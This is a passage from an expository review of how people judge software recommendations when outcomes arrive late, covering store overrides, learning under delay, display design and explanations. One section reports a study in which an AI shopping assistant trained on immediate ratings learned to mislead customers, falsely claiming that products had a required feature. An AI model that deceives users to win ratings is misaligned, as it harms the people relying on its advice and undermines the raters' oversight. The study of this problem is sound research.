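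Before the experiments, the researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price. The first experiment covered only the lowest-ranked half, with about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage is so high partly because some of these products had been losing money, so the starting profit was small.

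The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of every rank. For the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly. However, blocking overrides in the upper half of the ranking reduced profit, so managers had been right to make them. Blocking those in the lower half seemed to raise profit again, but this time the increase could have been due to chance.

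Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which is long enough to see how a price affects sales but not what happens to unsold clothes at the end of the season. A manager who discounts a coat in October may be trying to avoid a much larger discount in January, and a two-week experiment would mainly measure the cost of the October discount.

### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

The supermarket study on stockouts uses a distinction from Sun and colleagues' (2022) study of warehouse workers. People sometimes override software because they have information it lacks, and sometimes because they don't understand its recommendation. The store managers who moved orders to quiet days had information about the work of shelving that the software lacked. The staff who cut orders after a stockout had no extra information and had misread sales figures that the software also used.

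The two kinds of override can look alike. If the warehouse planner raises an order, the software records the same change whether the planner has overlooked stock already on order or knows that the supplier has slowed down.

The size of a change isn't a dependable guide either. The supermarket study used later data from two more shops, where staff had cut 842 orders. In 688 cases, the shop carried less stock and the product still lasted until the next delivery. In the other 154, it sold out. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had blocked certain cuts.

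| Cuts refused | Number refused | Cases where the product had sold out | Change in profit | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The percentages in the last two columns have different bases. Profit on a unit was about four times the cost of holding it, so a 1% increase in profit would offset about a 4% increase in holding costs. On this measure, refusing small cuts would have lost money and refusing large ones would have gained some. Refusing cuts after a stockout would have gained the most, although it affected the fewest decisions. Forty percent of those cuts were followed by another stockout, compared with 20% of the small cuts and 15% of the large ones. No shop tried these rules, and the calculation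 ignored customers who would have bought a similar product instead.

The rule about recent stockouts works better because it applies when people are likely to misread the evidence. A company with long lead times could look for similar situations, for example by asking for a second opinion when a planner raises an order while an unusually large amount is already in the pipeline. None of the field studies tested such a rule.

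Zalando's ranking is a more general filter, but it relies on the software's own forecasts, so an override based on something the forecasts leave out could rank low for that reason. The researchers checked the ranking against the profit that followed and found it informative on average. The experiments don't show how many well-informed overrides ended up in the lower half.

People may also step in at the wrong times. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* reports a field experiment in which store managers delayed orders that the software recommended, placed orders when it recommended none, and increased the amounts when they followed it. They departed from its advice most when its forecasts were most accurate, and followed it most when its forecasts were worst and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The study suggests that managers trusted themselves when demand was steady and the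 task seemed easy, and relied on the software when demand was hard to predict.

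## What people learn when the outcome arrives late

A planner who keeps rejecting good recommendations should eventually learn to stop from the shortages that follow, but only if the planner connects each shortage with the decision that caused it. Researchers call this problem **credit assignment**, which Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, describe as linking a delayed outcome to each of the actions that came before it.

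### Tracing a shortage back to an order

Suppose a warehouse places one order a day and each delivery takes 42 days. On day 60 it runs out of stock, 30 units short of what customers want. Only orders placed by day 18, at least six weeks earlier, could have prevented the shortage. But the planner best remembers the 42 orders placed since then, which are still on their way.

Overlapping decisions make the cause harder to find. A warehouse could be 30 units short because one order was 30 units too small or because fifteen orders were each 2 units too small. Since a stock adds up its flows, nobody can tell from its level alone which order was wrong. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) describes the same difficulty in organisations, where earlier actions affect present performance through the resources they built up.

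Outside events can have the same effect as a bad order:

shortage = units under-ordered + units the supplier failed to deliver + sales above forecast

If the supplier delivered everything and sales were 25 units above forecast, the orders account for only 5 of the 30 missing units. A planner without the delivery and sales records might blame the software for all 30. Even with the records, the planner has to decide whether the forecast was reasonable when the software made it.

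### Learning without understanding

People can learn to control a system without knowing how it works. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (Holt and Osman, 2017) describes a well-known experiment in which participants adjusted the number of workers in a simulated sugar factory to keep production on target. They did better than chance, but most couldn't explain how the factory behaved. One explanation is that they remembered what had worked in similar situations and repeated it, which psychologists call **instance-based learning**.

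An operator might judge recommendations the same way, by recalling that a similar switching plan worked on a similar day. Holt and Osman point out that this kind of learning needs immediate feedback and frequent repetition. A simulator can supply both, but a planner who orders winter coats once a year gets neither. In the Tilburg supply chain game, even ten rounds with a capable adviser had no measurable effect on what players learned.

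Knowing what causes an outcome should help more when the outcome arrives late. Someone who knows that deliveries take six weeks can tell which orders to examine after a shortage. Holt and Osman discuss models of how people acquire such knowledge, including an early model of how novices and experts steered a simulated ship that responded slowly. Other models describe how people update their beliefs about causes as evidence comes in. These other models suit tasks simple enough for people to tell the causes apart, and by 2017 researchers had not applied them directly to controlling a system.

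People also use rules of thumb. For example, they may keep increasing something while results improve and reduce it when results get worse. If an action's first effect is the opposite of its lasting effect, this rule leads them to adjust in the wrong direction.

### Learning the wrong lesson

In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman describe factory managers who responded to production shortfalls by pressing employees to work harder and spend less time on maintenance and improvement. Output rose at first, but the reduced maintenance caused breakdowns later. The managers concluded that pressure worked and that their employees were lazy.

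Suppose a manager moves some hours from maintenance to production whenever output falls. Each move raises weekly output by 5 units immediately but lowers it by 10 units starting two months later.

| Change | Weekly output before | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Second | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| Third | 90 | 95 | 85 |

Output rises by 5 units after each of the three changes, so the manager sees each one as a success while the factory loses 15 units a week. If software had recommended the changes, a checker would have the same reasons to trust the software.

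Rahmandad and colleagues used a simulation to find out whether more sophisticated learners would avoid the trap. Each simulated learner divided 100 units of effort among three activities, such as process improvement, maintenance and production, for 240 periods. The result depended on the amounts A, B and C that went to them:

result = A^(1/2) × B^(1/3) × C^(1/6)

The best division is a half, a third and a sixth. There is only one peak, so a learner who keeps making improvements will reach it. The researchers compared four methods of learning, first without any delay.

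| Method | How the learner decides | Share of the best result, no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Favours divisions that preceded good results | 93.8% |
| Myopic search | Tries nearby divisions and moves towards better ones | 97.4% |
| Correlation | Does more of an activity if results rise and fall with it | 99.8% |
| Regression | Fits the correct type of formula to all past results | 99.7% |

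Choosing a division at random and never changing it achieved 74.5% on average. The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods. The learners still assumed the effect was immediate, so they credited each result to their current division, although part of it came from an earlier one. As the delay grew, all four methods eventually did worse than the random choice. Many learners settled on a poor division and stopped looking for a better one.

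In 3,000 further runs, the researchers varied the real delay and the delay the learners assumed. Each additional period of error in the assumed delay lowered the result by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the method. For a given error, a longer delay clearly lowered the result only for the correlation method. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), the published version of the study, reports that all four methods reliably found the best division when the learner judged the delays correctly.

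Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that these learners could not revise their beliefs about the delay. A person might notice that something was wrong and test a different assumption.

Experiments with people nevertheless show a similar problem. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 people ran a simulated service company by setting pay and structuring the work. They could keep labour costs low with simple, standardised jobs, or pay more and build a capable workforce. The second strategy was 50% more profitable in the long run but reduced profits at first. Participants practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters and then chose a final strategy.

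People who experienced longer delays chose lower pay and simpler work, and their companies performed worse. Random fluctuations in the results also reduced performance when delays were short, but made little difference when delays were long. Delays, fluctuations and personal background together explained no more than 7% of the variation in what people chose or achieved.

Rahmandad and Gary (2023), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, also used a simulated service company and included experienced managers. Longer delays drew managers and other participants towards strategies with quick returns. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs and did worse than the others when the task didn't fit those beliefs. Experience may therefore help a checker while a system behaves as usual, but make it harder to notice that the system has changed.

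### Two advisers and one result

When a checker receives advice from more than one AI, bad advice from any of them could cause a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval game. Players had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Both had learned by trial and error in a simulated version of the game.

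Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. Their score was the damage they did to the enemy carrier minus the damage to their own. Each person played two practice games and six test games. The researchers analysed data from 26 of the 30 participants.

The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. Players scored higher when they sent defenders later and a few at a time, probably because each aircraft could operate for only two minutes. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score.

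After a bad game, however, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, even if they kept the same approach to defence. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. The attack adviser favoured early attacks, so players who switched to later ones were in effect overriding the adviser whose advice mattered less. Some players changed their defence after a bad game, but often not to the late, gradual approach that worked best.

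Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and held aircraft in reserve, but they inferred this from the players' moves. They asked players about the advice after each game but did not analyse the answers. They also assigned the strategy labels themselves and identified the best strategy from scores in these particular games.

The sample was small, and no group received faster feedback for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the misdirected change was due to the delay. The difficulty also varied between games, so players may have been adjusting to a different opponent. They could follow the score during play, which gave them more to learn from than a planner gets while waiting six weeks for a delivery.

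### How long a fault can stay hidden

Even a company with perfect records needs enough outcomes to distinguish a fault from bad luck. Suppose software makes one recommendation a day, each outcome becomes known after 42 days, and 10% of outcomes are normally bad. A fault then raises this to 20%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an online statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of outcomes the company needs:

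n = ((a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the normal share of bad outcomes and p₁ is the share with the fault. Setting a to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. Setting b to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fault:

n = ((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 69

The outcome of the 69th recommendation after the fault began becomes known on day 111. By then, the software has issued 111 recommendations. For other systems, the calculation is

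recommendations issued = outcomes needed + recommendations per day × delay in days

With 69 outcomes, the company would raise the alarm at 12 bad ones, compared with about 7 in normal times. The formula is approximate, and the actual chance of reaching 12 is about 75%. NIST also gives a correction that raises the requirement to 79 outcomes, or 121 recommendations.

The next table applies the uncorrected formula to smaller and larger faults. The last two columns show the average number of extra bad outcomes each fault causes among the recommendations issued before the company has enough evidence.

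| Bad outcomes with the fault | Outcomes needed | Recommendations issued, 42-day delay | Extra bad outcomes, no delay | Extra bad outcomes, 42-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 253 | 295 | 13 | 15 |
| 20% | 69 | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| 30% | 20 | 62 | 4 | 12 |

The delay adds little to the harm from a small fault, because the company would need many outcomes to detect it anyway. But the delay triples the harm from the largest fault in the table, which the company would otherwise detect quickly.

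If the company stops the software on day 111, it will still be waiting for the outcomes of 42 recommendations. About 8 of those outcomes will be bad unless someone can cancel or correct the actions. Making recommendations more often would shorten the wait but increase the number of recommendations at risk. At ten a day, the company would have its 69 outcomes within a week of the first one, but by then the software would have issued about 490 recommendations.

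The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the company tests only outcomes from after the fault began. Nobody knows when that was, and including earlier outcomes would dilute the evidence. Repeating the test daily would produce more false alarms. The formula also treats outcomes as independent, but one bad order can cause shortages on several days.

A checker can sometimes find the fault sooner by looking for its cause. For instance, if the supplier has slowed down, the first late delivery is a reason to check the delivery time set in the software, long before the company has counted enough shortages to detect the fault.

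### When acting on a warning removes the evidence

Suppose software warns that a warehouse will run out of a product in six weeks, and the planner orders more. Six weeks later the warehouse has plenty. The planner can't tell from the stock level alone whether the extra order prevented a shortage or the warning was a false alarm.

The problem gets worse when planners choose which warnings to act on. Suppose the software gives 100 warnings, 60 of them correct, and an extra order always prevents the shortage.

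| What the planner does | Warnings | Correct warnings | Shortages that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders more | 80 | 55 | 0 |
| Ignores the warning | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Of the 100 warnings, 60 were correct, but only 5 were followed by a shortage because the planner prevented the other 55. The software therefore seems to raise more false alarms than it does. Looking only at the 20 warnings the planner ignored also underestimates its accuracy. Just a quarter of those were correct, because the planner ignored the least convincing ones. If the planner had ignored 20 warnings at random, about 12 shortages would have followed, which matches the true rate of 60%. Zalando blocked managers' discounts at random for a similar reason, but a grid operator can't let lines overload to test a warning system.

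To judge a warning after acting on it, the planner needs to know what would have happened if they had ignored it. Rahmandad and colleagues note that such information is hard to obtain, and they cite a theory that people look instead at which events tend to occur together. That would mislead this planner. If the planner acted on every warning, all remaining shortages would occur when the software had given no warning, so the software would seem to be wrong every time.

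Sometimes a simple calculation can show whether the warning was correct. If the planner ordered 30 extra units and the stock fell to 12 at its lowest, the warehouse would have been 18 units short without them, so the warning was correct. If the stock never fell below 45, the extra order was unnecessary. This works only if the extra stock didn't change sales or later orders. A grid operator would have to recalculate the power flows for the arrangement they didn't use, so the answer would depend on a model.

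An action can also produce false evidence that it was right, as happened when the supermarket staff made cuts after a stockout. In the factories that Rahmandad and colleagues describe, managers left employees little time for process improvement and then came to believe that it didn't work there.

*Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a largely conceptual paper, describes feedback in complex systems as often "late, distorted, or endogenous". Feedback is endogenous when the system's own decisions helped produce it. A company that trains or evaluates software on records of such feedback can therefore repeat the planner's mistake, for example by treating every warning that wasn't followed by a shortage as a false alarm.

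### Training an AI on ratings given too early

Companies often train language models with **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people rate advice before anyone acts on it, they are rating the outcome they expect. The model can then get better ratings by making the raters too optimistic about that outcome.

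Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, demonstrated this with shopping assistants based on small language models. A simulated customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which of three products had it. The researchers scored the customer's decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, the score was

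lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid

A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings used in training. When it rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, the ratings rose during training while the customer's actual score fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

The researchers' alternative was hindsight simulation, in which a simulated customer made a decision, found out whether the product had the required feature, and only then gave a rating. An assistant trained on these later ratings correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Later ratings also worked better in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

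Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people recruited online. Each person used one assistant in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated it immediately after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

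| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, first ratings did not correlate significantly with actual scores. A company that collected only first ratings could not have known from them that one assistant was giving much worse advice.

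The ratings used in training came from a language model, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people supplied them. In a separate check of ten scenarios, the language model preferred the same assistant as most human participants every time, and its purchasing decisions matched theirs 95% of the time.

The outcome was also much simpler than in a warehouse or power grid. The customer only needed to learn whether a product had one feature, while the outcome of a warehouse order depends on weeks of sales and deliveries. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation can help even if the simulation is inaccurate, provided it doesn't use the assistant's claims to predict the outcome. The assistant then can't improve its rating by exaggerating, but the simulation's other errors remain. If the simulation assumes a delivery time of three weeks when the supplier takes four, the ratings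 will favour orders that suit the wrong delivery time.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping it after N steps can distort the comparison between two choices by at most

γ^(N+1) × r ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r is the difference between the best and worst possible result in a single step. With γ at 0.9 and r at 1, this limit falls from 9 without any simulated future to 3.9 after eight steps and 1.1 after twenty. A large cost can still lie just beyond the end, like the pump's breakdown in the earlier example.

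Similar problems could arise if a company trained its ordering software on planners' approvals. Planners approve each order weeks before any surplus arrives, so if they overlook stock already on order, their approvals would train the software to leave it out too.

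## Displays that show hidden state, delays and the predicted course

A checker has to wait for the outcome, but many of its causes, such as goods on order or heat building up in a power line, already exist at the time of the decision. Most screens show these causes as separate readings, if at all, so people have to work out the combined effect themselves.

Changing the format of the readings still leaves people to calculate the total themselves. Cronin and colleagues replaced the department store's line graph with a table or written sentences, but these still gave only the arrivals and departures. A display that showed the number of people in the store would remove the calculation. People could then find the fullest minute by finding the peak of a line, which nearly all the MIT students could do.

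The quantity a display should compute depends on the decision it supports. A planner needs the total of what is in stock and on its way, while a tank operator needs to know whether the level will pass the alarm threshold.

### Adding up the pipeline

After the leak in the warehouse, the planner wants 20 units on the shelf and normally has another 20 on order, so the two should add up to 40. The ordering rule that counts the pipeline can then be written more simply:

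order = 10 + ½ × (40 − stock − on order)

| Week | Stock | On order | Total | Short of 40 by | Recommended order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 34 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 29 | 37 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 1.5 | 10.75 |

The total shows a checker why the order should shrink while the stock on the shelf stays at 8. The checker also needs to see the target beside the total, just as Zara's managers needed a figure to compare with the expected revenue.

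The total can also hide a problem. In the earlier example of a supplier slowing down, the warehouse ends up with 10 units on the shelf and 30 on order. These also add up to 40, so the display shows no shortfall. A list of due dates would let the checker see that a delivery was late.

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested a related display in the beer game. Eleven teams of four business students played for 48 weeks without any advice. Everyone knew that customers were equally likely to want any number of cases from 0 to 8 each week. Another eleven teams faced the same demand but also had a bar chart, updated weekly, of the stock or backlog at all four positions.

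| Position | Variance of orders, no chart | Variance of orders, with chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

Players who simply passed on customer demand would have had a variance of about 6.7, so even with the chart the factory's orders varied more than five times as much as necessary. The small reductions for retailers and wholesalers could be due to chance. The evidence for an overall reduction is also modest, since it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test.

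Players who had the chart still neglected goods on order. Without the chart, an extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, and an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. With the chart, the figures were 0.19 and 0.03. Under the best rule, both would be 1. All 44 players without the chart gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock, as did 42 of the 44 who had it.

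Croson and Donohue think the distributors and factories improved because they could see their customers' stock, which let them anticipate those customers' orders and react less to them. They suggest that companies start by showing the retailer's stock to the factory, which may help more than showing the factory's stock to the retailer.

But the chart left out goods in transit. Players could see a supplier's backlog, which might explain a late delivery, but not how much was on its way to them. The experiment shows that seeing everyone's stock isn't enough to make people account for goods they've ordered but not yet received, though it leaves open whether showing them a total of stock and orders would do so.

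### Drawing the expected course

A **predictor display** shows the course a system is likely to follow from its present state. It is meant to reduce stock-flow failure, since people no longer have to work out the future level from the flows. It is also meant to keep people from correcting a problem again before the first correction has had time to work.

In *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, Warner (1969) traces predictive displays to work by Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953. C. R. Kelley later developed the idea for human operators and tested it on a simulated submarine. Submarines and large ships respond slowly, so someone who steers by the present position alone tends to turn too late and then too far. In *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, from the early 1980s, Clark, Banks and colleagues proposed predictive displays for nuclear plants,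 which had not yet tried them.

The usual method is to run a model of the system much faster than real time. Sensors give the model the present state, the model computes what happens next, and the screen draws the result. The model then starts again from new readings. How far ahead it reaches is

prediction span = speed of the model × length of each run

Clark and colleagues quote an example from Kelley in which the model runs 500 times faster than real time and restarts 50 times a second, so each run predicts about 10 seconds ahead.

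The model also needs an assumption about what the operator will do. The prediction can be based on the controls staying as they are, or the operator can try a setting on the model before applying it to the real system. If the model only follows the real controls, trying a setting also affects the real system. Warner cites a simulated spacecraft rendezvous in which people used 16% to 30% less fuel when the display predicted the effect of hypothetical control actions.

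Clark and colleagues illustrate the display with the water level in a reactor vessel. The screen shows the level over the past 40 seconds and its predicted course over the next 40, with one line where low water would shut down the reactor and another where high water would shut down the turbine. If the level is falling slowly and the operator adds far too much water, the predicted curve immediately bends up towards the turbine line, so the operator can reduce the flow before the real level has risen much.

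A simpler method extends the recent trend without a model of the equipment. In the tank described earlier, the level rose by 6 units in the first hour and 4 in the second, reaching 60. The alarm sounds above 61. A straight line continues the latest rise of 4 units an hour. A curve can also allow for the rise slowing by 2 units each hour.

| End of hour | Straight line | Curve | Actual level, drain left alone | Actual level, drain opened |
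|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| 4 | 68 | 62 | 62 | 58 |
| 5 | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |

The curve is exactly right if nobody adjusts the drain, because the inflow happens to fall by the same amount every hour. It lets a checker see that the level will pass 61 even though the inflow is falling, so the advice to open the drain makes sense. But it can't show what opening the drain would achieve, because the past readings contain no information about that action. The display needs a model that includes the valve to show that.

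Engineers can also build such a model from recorded data. *Predictive displays for survey vessels* describes a model based on data from a 12-metre boat performing various manoeuvres. The model does not use a description of the hull or the physics. Helmsmen steered a figure-of-eight course by keeping the predicted position on the planned path. Inexperienced helmsmen stayed much closer to the path with the display than without it.

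Other tests also favoured prediction, though not on every measure. Clark and colleagues report a comparison of four displays in a simulated submarine. People kept to their course equally well with all four, but avoided a homing torpedo significantly better with the predictor. Warner had people move an object with inertia to a target as fast as possible, which depended on reversing the control at the right moment. They timed the reversal consistently well when they could try out actions on the predictive model, and almost as well when the predictive display only followed the real controls. Without prediction, they generally did worse the further ahead they had to think.

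These tasks lasted seconds or minutes, and no software recommended an action. Clark and colleagues concede that some of the early experiments were closer to demonstrations. The case for using predictors in slower systems therefore rests mainly on the argument that people need more help the further ahead they have to think.

### When the predicted curve is wrong

Suppose the tank's display assumes that the drain valve responds immediately, when it takes an hour. At the end of the second hour, the operator tries opening the drain on the model, and the predicted curve stays at 60. The operator then opens the real drain, but the level rises to 62 and the alarm sounds. Warner describes a similar result from research on automatic aircraft landing, where a model that responded faster than the aircraft caused overshoots, and one that responded too slowly made the whole system slow.

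The display could show the error by keeping the earlier predicted curve on screen beside the actual level. The two would be 2 units apart by the end of the third hour. In a warehouse with a six-week delivery time, the same comparison would take six weeks.

A model that is accurate in normal operation can also be wrong when something breaks. Clark and colleagues mention the open relief valve at Three Mile Island, which caused large changes in several readings, including the water level in the reactor vessel. A predictor that assumed the valve was closed would have drawn the wrong curve at the time operators most needed an accurate prediction.

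Predictions can also be wrong because of what they assume the operator will do, especially over long periods. Warner warns that a one-minute prediction with fixed controls can mislead if the operator will need to adjust them repeatedly during that minute. Similarly, a six-week stock forecast that assumes no further orders will show the warehouse running out even if the planner is doing everything right.

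Warner cites early studies in which predictions from an inaccurate model still improved control, although people took longer to learn and the predictions were useful over a shorter period.

### Putting physical constraints on the screen

In the early 1990s, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed **ecological interface design**, a method of showing on screen the rules that govern a system. Designers first describe the system at several levels. In a plant that heats water, the top level is the plant's purpose, such as supplying enough water at the right temperature. Below this are the balances of mass and energy, then the flows, then the settings of pumps and valves. The screen shows how these levels are connected, so an operator can trace a wrong temperature down to a valve or see what a valve is for.

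Researchers tested the method in a microworld called DURESS, and later DURESS II. Its operator uses eight valves, two pumps and two heaters to supply two reservoirs, keeping one at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting a demand for water from each. A conventional display shows the equipment as a diagram, with readings and settings. The ecological display adds graphics that compare what enters each reservoir with what leaves it. For each reservoir, a line connects the inflow of water on one scale to the outflow on another. The line is vertical when the two are equal and slanted otherwise, so the operator can see at a glance whether the water level will change.

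This graphic targets the correlation heuristic by making people compare the inflow with the outflow. It shows which way the level is moving, but not where it will be in an hour.

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change* reports two experiments with this microworld. Participants had no adviser or automatic control. In each trial, they had to start the plant and hold all four targets for five minutes. Each person spent about 25 hours on 80 trials.

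In the first experiment, eight engineering students used the conventional display and eight used the ecological one. For the last 20 trials, the researchers changed how fast the equipment responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower. In the second experiment, 16 other people learned to use the ecological display. For the last 20 trials, the researchers distorted the scales on the balance graphics for half of them and the scales on individual components for the rest. With the scales distorted, a vertical line no longer meant that inflow and outflow were equal. The table shows how much longer people took than in comparable normal trials.

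| What changed in the last 20 trials | Total time | Time to first reach the targets | Time to settle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response speed, conventional display | +43% | +99% | +112% |
| Response speed, ecological display | +24% | +93% | +58% |
| Scales of the balance graphics | +33% | +41% | +228% |
| Scales of the components | +14% | +27% | +110% |

The change in the plant's response speed delayed both groups about equally in first reaching the targets. The ecological display helped in the next stage, where misjudging a delay does the most harm. People with the conventional display spent longer overshooting and correcting. All eight people with the ecological display later described adapting their actions to the plant's speed, compared with four of the eight with the conventional one.

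The second experiment suggests that people were using the balance graphics, because distorting these hurt their performance more than distorting the component readings did. It also means that an error in such a graphic can seriously hurt performance.

Two people using the conventional display, which lacked the graphics, coped well with the changes after working out simple formulas, such as setting the second heater to a third of the water demand. They could compute the missing quantity themselves because the target temperatures never changed. With only eight people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. Even the slowest equipment in these trials responded within minutes.

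Experienced operators may gain less from ecological displays in familiar situations. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues tested them with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The displays gave operators an advantage in scenarios the plant was not designed for, where they could not rely on procedures, but the researchers did not find the same benefit in scenarios that procedures covered.

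### When the readings are wrong

An ecological display uses sensor readings to draw the system's constraints, so a faulty sensor can produce a convincing but wrong picture. But the constraints can expose the fault. If 12 units flow into a tank in an hour and 6 flow out, the level must rise by 6. If the gauge shows a rise of only 4, either a reading is wrong or the tank is leaking. The operator can spot this mismatch without waiting for an outcome if the screen shows all three readings together.

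*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) reviews several studies in which people diagnosed faults better with ecological displays than with conventional ones. In a study by Burns, people noticed faults fastest when the display kept related readings more separate, but diagnosed the faults fastest and most accurately when it combined those readings most closely.

Borst and colleagues then tested whether such a display would help people catch bad advice. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated air traffic. A circular diagram around each aircraft showed its possible speeds and headings, with triangles marking those that would bring it too close to another aircraft. From time to time, an adviser proposed a change of course or speed and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant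 rejected it. The researchers had scripted the advice but told participants that a computer generated it.

In some scenarios, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, so its triangles were in the wrong place, and three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. All participants could compare the diagram with the radar picture. Half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

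In complex traffic, the group with highlighting was significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the error. But both groups often accepted the wrong advice, and the difference in their rejection rates could be due to chance. Two of the three people who worked from the triangles to the aircraft rejected most of the wrong advice. Most participants with highlighting started from the aircraft instead, which took more effort in busy traffic.

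The rules of the experiment explain part of this. Participants could steer an aircraft only after receiving advice about it, and ten of the 16 used the advice mainly as a way to take control. Many accepted a proposal and then changed the aircraft's course themselves, so accepting advice didn't always mean believing it.

Borst and colleagues argue that a display showing every workable action also gives people more reasons to prefer their own choice, even when the advice is good. Such a display may lead people to accept bad advice less often but reject good advice more often, though their experiment was too small to measure this trade-off.

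*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a simpler screen that shows controllers the planned path of every aircraft, the points where the software expects to issue instructions, and warnings of conflicts. Controllers could open more detailed views of the software's reasoning but would not see them by default. The screen is a predictor display for the software's plan, and it should let controllers spot two paths that come too close together. As with GridOptions, however, it can't reveal an error in predictions that both the plan and the display use.

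## Explanations, alternative options and simulation of a recommendation

A display can show an operator where the level in a tank is heading without showing why the software recommends opening the drain, or whether another action would work better. Designers have tried to provide this information by having the software explain each recommendation, offer several options to compare, or simulate the action before anyone carries it out.

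### Explaining a choice by its later effects

In a slow system, software often recommends an action because of what it expects to happen weeks later. A learned policy typically chooses the action with the highest value, which is the total of all the rewards it expects:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the expected reward in the first step, r₂ in the second, and so on, with costs counted as negative rewards. As before, γ is the discount on later steps. A checker who sees only the total can't tell when the gains and losses are expected.

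One remedy is to show the expected reward for each step separately. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does this for programs that play Atari games, and can also compare two possible actions step by step. Retraining the programs to produce the breakdown had little effect on how well they played. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also breaks reward down by type, so a plant operator could see energy savings and repair costs separately.

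In the earlier pump example, a checker could learn from this that postponing maintenance saves 8 a week but that the pump breaks down in week 10, at a cost of 100.

| Week | Effect of postponing, 8-week horizon | Effect of postponing, 12-week horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | +8 each week | +8 each week |
| 9 | Not counted | +8 |
| 10 | Not counted | −92 |
| 11 and 12 | Not counted | +8 each week |
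| Total | +64 | −4 |

With the 12-week horizon, the total of −4 looks like a near tie, but the breakdown shows a steady saving and one large loss. The 8-week breakdown ends before the loss. A checker who expects the pump to last about ten weeks could see that this horizon is too short. But if the software has no information that the pump is wearing out, the breakdown will show +8 in every week, because it contains only the software's predictions.

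Other methods start from the checker's own idea. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one by Sreedharan and colleagues in which the user proposes a different sequence of actions. The explanation shows that this sequence misses the goal, leads to a forbidden state, or costs more than the software's plan.

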